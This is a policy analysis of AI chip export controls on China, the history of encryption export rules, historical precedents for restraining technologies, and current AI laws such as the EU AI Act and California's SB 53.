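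In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Someone posted it on the internet and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. His supporters also noticed that the export rules didn't cover printed books. MIT Press published the program's source code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

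The government loosened its encryption controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's ordinary export list, and it allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 it let companies export products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

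### Why the encryption rules failed and what they delayed

Export licences regulate sellers and shipments, but PGP had no seller, and once a copy had reached one foreign computer, people could copy it again for free without going through customs. Foreign programmers also didn't need American software, because researchers had published the main methods in the 1970s. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. By then the rules mostly took business away from American companies, which lobbied hard against them. A federal judge had also ruled that source code is a form of speech, which weakened the controls' legal standing.

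Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted encryption developers and promoted mandatory backdoors, and that these efforts collapsed "within five years". But Phil Zimmermann, the developer of PGP, was never charged, and the Clipper chip was voluntary. The export limits also lasted longer than five years, remaining in place for almost nine years after PGP appeared.

The export limits delayed strong encryption for ordinary users outside the United States by about five years, counting from the first commercial browsers. People who wanted strong encryption could get it almost from the start, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and abroad that was usually weak until 2000. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

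### Four chokepoints in the supply of AI chips

Nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Making an AI chip requires a design, lithography machines, an advanced factory and specialized memory, and a few companies dominate the supply of each.

Design is the weakest of these chokepoints. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD is a smaller rival. Both are American, but Chinese companies such as Huawei also design capable chips, and they have more trouble getting chips made than designing them.

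A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest features, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories can print fairly fine features with ASML's older machines by exposing the same wafer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and creates more chances for defects. China is still a large customer for the older machines. It will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

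TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The United States can restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese customers because TSMC's factories rely on American tools and software, and American law can require a licence for foreign goods made with them. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, is several years behind TSMC.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make almost all of it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that Epoch AI considers a shortage of HBM the main obstacle to larger Chinese chip production. A company that can make a million processors but has memory for 300,000 can ship only 300,000 finished chips.

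### The chip rules since October 2022

| Date | American rule or decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast AI chips with fast links between them, and for advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 with slower links |
| October 2023 | New limits on total performance and performance per unit of chip area | Sales of the A800 and H800 ended, and Nvidia designed the H20 |
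| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and more tools | Chinese chipmakers relied on stocks and domestic suppliers |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with quotas for most of the world | The Trump administration never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
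| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales considered case by case, for 25% of the revenue | Few deliveries before August 2026 |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Some companies cancelled or halted deals |

Until 2025, Nvidia responded to each tightening of the controls by designing a chip that barely met the new limits. For the A800, it cut the speed at which chips exchange data by a third but kept their processing power the same. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model that made it famous, on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to buy until the October 2023 rule. The H20 had about a seventh of the processing power of the H100, Nvidia's top chip in 2023, but plenty of memory. This made it poor for training models but good for running them.

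The H200 was a much larger concession because it has more than six times the H20's processing power. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

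None of the approved chips had shipped by May (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In July a Commerce official told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was also restricting the trade, approving imports case by case and requiring ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

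Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the three months to October, before it stopped shipping them, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

### The November 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

Under earlier American rules, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. The Commerce Department began to close this gap on 16 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception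 for American companies. The new rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the trained parameters of AI models.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s or H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives the same figure.

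At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% use, a cluster of that size would need about 130 days to perform the 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI lists for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the same cluster seven years. The rule therefore lets companies train models like those of late 2024 on rented chips but makes it hard to train a frontier model that way. A company could also rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, but this would be much less useful for one big training run than for running models and small experiments.

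Congress may go further. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century but had not yet done so this year. Eastland describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier draft that would have made the ban permanent.
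- The Match Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking tools and extend American controls to their companies if they refused. A late change lets companies such as ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China if they get American permission.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to track their location or inventory, which could also help inspectors check compliance with a treaty.

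Part of the momentum for stricter controls came from a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a milder bill. The chokepoints change slowly, but the political will to use them has reversed several times since April 2025. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group expects future policy to fall between bargaining over the controls and strict enforcement.

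### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States and less than 10% to China, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. A 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security put the American share at about 74%. China received 18% of the chips, so its average chip had little more than half the power of the world average. The American share grew from 60–63% of each year's new capacity in 2022–24 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

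The gap between the leading American and Chinese AI companies is even wider. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. According to ServerNews, IFP puts China's total compute at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips.

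China's own largest projects are still small compared with the largest American ones. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examines a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips. It has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the gap between American and Chinese models is how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind on its Capabilities Index since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The figure for any single model is much less certain. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, covers about six points, or roughly five months of progress at the frontier.

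This method probably understates the American lead because it uses release dates. American companies often keep their best models internal for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason.

Another comparison is between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and proprietary ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days until an open-weight model matches an earlier frontier score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch finds a similar average lag of four months since January 2026. It also puts the gap at eight points on its index, or nearly seven months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. A lag measured on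 release day may leave out the time a country or company spends waiting for its next good model, so summaries of the same scores can differ by months.

User preferences suggest that the models are closer still. On the Arena website, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports this as a gap of 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the rating formula, a 39-point gap means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The votes may reflect performance on everyday questions, which both models answer well, more than on long research tasks.

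### What the gap does not show about the controls

The export controls may have caused only part of the seven-month gap, because American companies also started earlier and have much more money. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Amazon can buy any chip it can afford, yet on Raschka's measure its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, almost three months further back than Kimi. The controls could also have caused a delay of more than seven months, since China might have taken the lead if it had been free to buy chips.

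The effect of the controls depends on how much compute Chinese companies would have had without them. IFP's estimates, as ChinaTalk reports them, imply that 16 times as much compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models, which leaves roughly the observed gap.

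If the American advantage would have been fourfold without the controls, instead of 16-fold, then the controls account for two doublings, or six and a half months, and about half that once copying is taken into account. If the advantage would have been eightfold without them, they account for less than two months after copying.

Licence applications suggest how many more chips China would have bought without the controls. Companies applied for 3.4 million H200s, which have about the same processing power as H100s. These would have increased China's total, equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, by about three-quarters. By the same method as before, going without them amounts to a delay of two or three months, before accounting for copying. This estimate may be too high if companies asked for more chips than they expected to get, but without the controls they would also have bought newer chips, which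 would raise it. From these figures, I think the controls have delayed China by months rather than years so far.

A better test would compare companies that are alike except in how much the rules affect them. The November rule makes this possible, because some Chinese laboratories rent most of their compute abroad and others own chips at home. Companies that already exceed the limit abroad have until about mid-February 2027 to get licences through their data centres. If both groups had been progressing at the same pace and the renters then fell behind, the rule would be the most likely cause. Researchers could also follow European laboratories that have little money but can buy any chip, to help separate the effect of the controls from the effect of a small budget.

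Early signs suggest that the chip controls are having some effect. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, and TSMC and Samsung reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The gap between American and Chinese models may grow to nine months, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But American companies began to block large-scale copying of their models at about the same time, so the controls would not be the only possible cause of a wider gap in 2027.

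### How chips and capabilities leak

Smuggling is the simplest way around the controls. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap of about $3 billion suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. The comparison also covers only one route. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

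Rented data centres are a larger and, until November, mostly legal source. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP expected them to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also cites a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

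Chinese companies can also make up for missing chips with distillation, training one model on another's outputs. American companies use enormous amounts of compute to have their models find solutions by trial and error, and a rival can train on those solutions without repeating the search. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

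Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since hidden more of its models' reasoning and blocked more of the accounts it finds suspicious, and it claims that these measures reduced the collection by 90–99%. ChinaTalk points out that a customer who uses Claude to write software must still be able to see the code Claude writes and the commands it runs, and a rival can train on those.

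How much distillation matters is uncertain. Saif Khan, a Washington policy researcher, thinks the gap could almost double without it, which is close to IFP's estimate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical and finds distillation's effect on Chinese models mixed and hard to measure. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, has argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

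China's dependence on American models also affects what would happen if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from American work. Only the homegrown capabilities would keep growing at their own pace if American companies produced nothing new for Chinese companies to copy.

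Open-weight models pose the same problem that defeated the encryption rules, because nobody can recall the copies once a company has posted a model's parameters. Most leading Chinese companies post their best models. Chip controls can delay the training of such a model but can't stop its spread once it is posted. They can still limit how much people do with it, because PGP ran on a home computer, whereas a large AI model needs several expensive chips to run at all and thousands to do the work of a research laboratory.

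### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics think the controls will backfire by giving China a reason to build its own industry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost customers. He sees the same happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia and AMD lost market share and the revenue that pays for research.

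Part of this is surely right. Chinese AI companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their orders help it improve. Huawei has said its next training chip will arrive in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

But the number of chips exaggerates China's progress. Epoch estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's shipments. Announcements are also a poor guide. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many accounts of Chinese success mistake ambitions for achievements. China also wanted independence before the controls began, and was subsidising its chip industry on a large scale well before 2022. In 2026 it limited H200 imports even when Washington was willing to allow them. Selling more American chips might therefore have increased China's dependence on them less than the critics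 expect.

The satellite comparison also leaves out chokepoints in the supply chain. European companies could already build satellites in 1998, so foreign buyers could turn to them. Nobody outside the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and they are hard to build even with a strong incentive to replace them. This is why limits on tools and memory matter more in the long run than limits on finished chips. If the United States banned only the chips, it would give Chinese manufacturers a protected market and still let them buy the tools and memory they need to supply it.

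The two sides may be right about different periods. Suppose Chinese factories would have needed 15 years to match TSMC, but the controls lead them to do it in 10. China would have less compute for most of the next decade than it would have had without them, and more after that. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on when advanced AI arrives, since a chip shortage in 2028 matters much more if companies are automating AI research then than if they do so in 2045.

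## How long past restraint lasted, and which of its conditions AI meets

Past restraint on technology has lasted from seven months, for two kinds of DNA experiment, to 58 years so far, for the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Technology | Means of restraint | Length | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Agreement among scientists | 7 months (1974–75) | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists adopted safeguards |
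| Gain-of-function research, first US pause | Withheld funding | 3 years 2 months (2014–17) | Some research | Case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function research, second US pause | Withheld funding | Almost 15 months (2025–26) | Some research | Became a ban on federal funding |
| Strong encryption | Export licences | About 5 years for ordinary foreign users | Sales abroad | Government dropped the limits |
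| AI chips for China | Export licences | 4 years so far, for a delay of probably months | Some sales | Still in force |
| Babies from edited embryos | Norms and national laws | 3 years from the first calls for restraint (2015–18) | Pregnancies | One scientist broke the norm, and laws tightened |
| New US reactors | Safety rules, high costs, weak demand | About 35 years | Construction | Companies began building again |
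| Human cloning | Norms and national laws | Almost 30 years so far | Births | Still holds |
| US nuclear tests | Moratorium | 34 years so far | Explosions | Still holds |
| Biological weapons | Treaty without inspectors | 54 years so far, with Soviet cheating for about 20 | Most national programmes | Still in force |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Treaty, inspection, export controls, alliances | 58 years so far | Most new national programmes | Still in force, with nine nuclear states |

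Halts on research have been short. The three in the table lasted between seven months and just over three years, and each covered only some of the experiments in its field. The restraints that have lasted for decades mostly stopped people from building, testing or using something while related research went on.

Limits on use can still slow research indirectly. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa argues that because companies built fewer reactors, they learned less about building them cheaply, so costs stayed high and discouraged further building. Korzekwa is unsure whether the same would happen with AI, since a company might develop a dangerous system while releasing very little.

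### Studies of many cases together

Grace argued in 2022 that holding back a valuable technology is common. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, an infection that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also describes an unintended delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic pressure behind new technologies is weaker than people assume.

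AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, went on to study individual cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

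The sums at stake were large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the lack of challenge trials during the covid pandemic cost $1–10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Opponents of geoengineering have stopped even small experiments. Harvard researchers planned a test flight in Sweden that would not have released any particles. According to *Efficacy of AI activism*, they put it on hold about a month after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people. Korzekwa thinks scientists have unusual power over a technology this early in its development, because their field is small and politicians defer to it. He doubts a similar taboo would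 work for AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it.

Heninger thinks most of the historical evidence on restraint concerns global pauses of about 50 years, so it is useful for judging a proposed 100-year pause but much less useful for judging a 1,000-year one. Several of these restraints began in the late 1960s or the 1970s and are still in force, so the 50-year figure partly reflects their age so far. Kelly's chart of past bans has the opposite bias, because it leaves out every ban that hasn't ended.

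Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, divides moratoriums into those that soon end and those that become lasting bans. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he gives the example of Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests does not fit this division neatly. Barnett counts it as one that later became law, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty.

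He gave a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He also thought such a ban would probably do more harm than good, partly because keeping it for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

### Missing cases and doubtful ones

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he lists technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, from a Soviet forerunner of the internet to a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Two of his examples come from AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may also have arrived decades late because early funding and attention went to a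 rival approach.

Maas gives two reasons for the undercount. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, while abandoned projects get little mention or leave no public record. And when a government gives up a promising technology because of its risks, people later tend to assume it would never have worked.

The opposite mistake is to count technologies that nobody badly wanted as examples of restraint. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments dropped because of their cost as well as their danger. Grace concedes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be useful.

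Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the AI Impacts cases is how strong the temptation was, which he thinks could have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from faster covid vaccines, but Pfizer and Moderna might have gained little by finishing two months earlier, because demand would still have been there. Challenge trials were also never completely off limits, since researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

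The missing cases make restraint look rarer than it was, and the doubtful ones make it look more powerful, so the two mistakes don't cancel out. To find out how often restraint succeeds, researchers would need a list of serious attempts to build dangerous technologies, chosen regardless of how they ended. The record of national nuclear weapons programmes comes closest, but even there nobody knows how many of the states that gave up would have done so without outside pressure.

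Many of the cases also involve only one or two countries. The United States stopped building reactors while other countries continued, so the length of the American halt doesn't measure how much it delayed the technology worldwide.

### The conditions behind long delays

Six conditions have tended to accompany long delays. Outsiders could see the inputs, few suppliers made them, substitutes did much the same job, the technology's benefits came slowly, the public feared it, and the leading states agreed to hold back. The ratings below are rough judgements.

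| Condition | US reactors (35 years) | Nuclear weapons (58 years so far) | Human cloning (almost 30 years so far) | Encryption (5 years) | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible inputs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Chips yes, methods no |
| Few suppliers | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Substitutes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Slow payoff | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Public fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
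| Agreement among leading states | No | Yes | Partly | Little | Not yet |

Public fear is the only condition that all three long cases clearly met, though for cloning it was largely moral disgust. None of the three met all six conditions, so AI wouldn't need to either.

AI's hardware is easy to see for now. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. But Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast and that developers are learning to train one model across several sites. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and is not the Barnett of the Mechanize essay.

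Better methods may also make the hardware harder to find, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of that reduction range from threefold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take only 100 of the same chips after about four years at the lower rate, or little more than one year at the higher rate. Korzekwa adds that a reactor under construction is easy to recognise, but a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

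A trained AI model is much harder to contain than a bomb. A few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train, and the parameters of the top open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Peter Barnett therefore thinks governments need to prevent dangerous models from being trained, because nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A country with the design of a bomb still needs scarce material to build one, so the long record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to what would happen after someone trains the first dangerous AI model.

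The small number of suppliers is a greater advantage for controlling AI. Many countries mine uranium, but only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. Peter Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, and notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. The advantage depends on cooperation between the governments of the countries where the suppliers are based, and it will shrink if Chinese factories catch up.

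Whether AI has good substitutes is disputed. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable but encourage AI for particular uses, such as medicine. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that hard limits on general capability would still leave room for an enormous AI industry. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize reply that tools that need a human will eventually lose to full automation.

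Substitutes also carry a risk for AI that they did not carry for nuclear power. Burning coal didn't bring anyone closer to building a reactor, but a thriving industry in limited AI would keep paying for chips, data centres and skilled researchers. If a ban on more general systems collapsed, companies could quickly switch these resources to building them.

AI clearly does not meet the condition of slow payoff. Maas found that several technologies that countries gave up had needed years of work before they could earn anything, whereas AI makes money at every stage. OpenAI's researchers already use agents worth thousands of dollars a day to develop the next models. Korzekwa expects companies to capture more of AI's value than they could with nuclear power or geoengineering. Superintelligence, the final step, might not pay off at all if nobody can control it, but that would not reduce the profit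 from the earlier steps.

Public fear can outweigh large profits. A German law of 2010 let nuclear plants run longer, which would have earned their owners about €73 billion in extra profit. After Fukushima, mass protests and the threat of losing elections to the Greens pushed the government to reverse the decision, and the last plants closed in April 2023. *Efficacy of AI activism* estimates, based on a few hours' research, that protests raised the chance of the nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points.

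The public could become more or less supportive of AI. Peter Barnett expects people to rely on AI more at work and for companionship, which would make a halt to AI development less popular. He also expects AI companies to lobby hard against a halt. Job losses and criminal misuse could turn people against AI. AI has not caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and Korzekwa found that opponents of nuclear power still cite such accidents decades later.

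AI most needs, and most clearly lacks, agreement among the leading states. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from that period that a new technology can briefly make radical agreements possible, and that rivals won't consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. American chip controls make it harder to agree on a plan that rivals consider fair, because they use the small number of suppliers against China, the country whose agreement matters most.

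Grace uses a simple game to show when agreement is possible. Two rivals each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if either side builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which each side loses everything it has, which is worth ten units.

With a 50% chance of disaster, building alone loses one unit on average, so neither side has a reason to build first. If the other side is building anyway, joining in loses six units and holding back loses ten. Each side should therefore do whatever the other does. With these payoffs, that holds for any chance of disaster between 45% and 90%, but below 45% each side should build regardless of what the other does. The payoffs are invented, as Grace acknowledges, but the game shows how two governments that want the same things could act differently because they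 disagree about the danger.

There are some grounds for hope. The United States and China lead both AI development and world politics, so a deal between them could bring in most other countries. Peter Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about international restraint, but allows that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

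### How long a delay is plausible

Restraint by scientists, funders or a single exporting country has usually lasted between several months and about five years. Restraint has lasted three to six decades where fear persisted or the leading states agreed to hold back. As of late 2026, AI yields benefits quickly and the leading states have no agreement to limit it, so the shorter range is the better guide to what policy would achieve. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and could check each other's compliance, a delay of several decades would have precedents, though improving methods might undermine a limit on compute much sooner.

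None of the restraints in the first table lasted 10 to 20 years and then ended. The common estimate that policy could delay advanced AI by a decade or two may still be right, but none of these cases is a close precedent for such a delay.

There are too few cases to estimate precisely how long restraint lasts. The American reactor halt, the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, the American test moratorium and the absence of human clones have lasted a combined 156 years, and only the reactor halt has ended. If such restraints were equally likely to end in any year, the best estimate of their average length would be 156 years. But with only one ending, the 95% confidence interval runs from 28 years to more than 6,000. The real uncertainty is greater, because people remember these cases for having lasted, and three of the four involve nuclear technology.

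The answer also depends on which technologies count as similar to AI. In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, compares it to general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity, which eventually spread almost everywhere. *Efficacy of AI activism* objects that individual tinkerers developed many of those technologies, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI, which makes it easier for governments to restrict. Even Suleyman's examples include long delays. By his account, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. But printing spread through the rest of Europe in the meantime, so the Ottoman delay is a precedent only for restraint by a single power.

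## AI laws in force and the bills before legislatures

Several governments already regulate the most capable AI models, but the main laws in Europe and the United States don't limit how large a model developers may train or how fast they may improve it.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Applies above | Power over training | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | Indirect | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
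| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Disclosure only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Disclosure only |
| White House Accord | Signed, without legal force | No threshold | None | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not passed | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Bars release until the developer complies |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Not passed | 10²⁵ FLOP for the pause | Halts it | Requires federal approval |

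The Californian threshold is ten times the European one. GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, is well above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

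Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that trained a model and never offered it in Europe would have no obligations under the Act. But a developer that plans to sell there must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

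A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to restricting training. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code could stop a training run only if a developer found the risks unacceptable or the Commission successfully challenged the developer's assessment.

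The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay makes little difference to how fast laboratories train new models, because these rules cover only how finished systems are used.

### California and New York

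California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

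SB 53 does not let the state block a training run or a release. But it requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, so a company that promised to stop training at some level of danger could break the law by continuing. This is a weak restraint, since a company can rewrite its plan if it publishes the change and gives a reason within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is just 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company this requirement covers.

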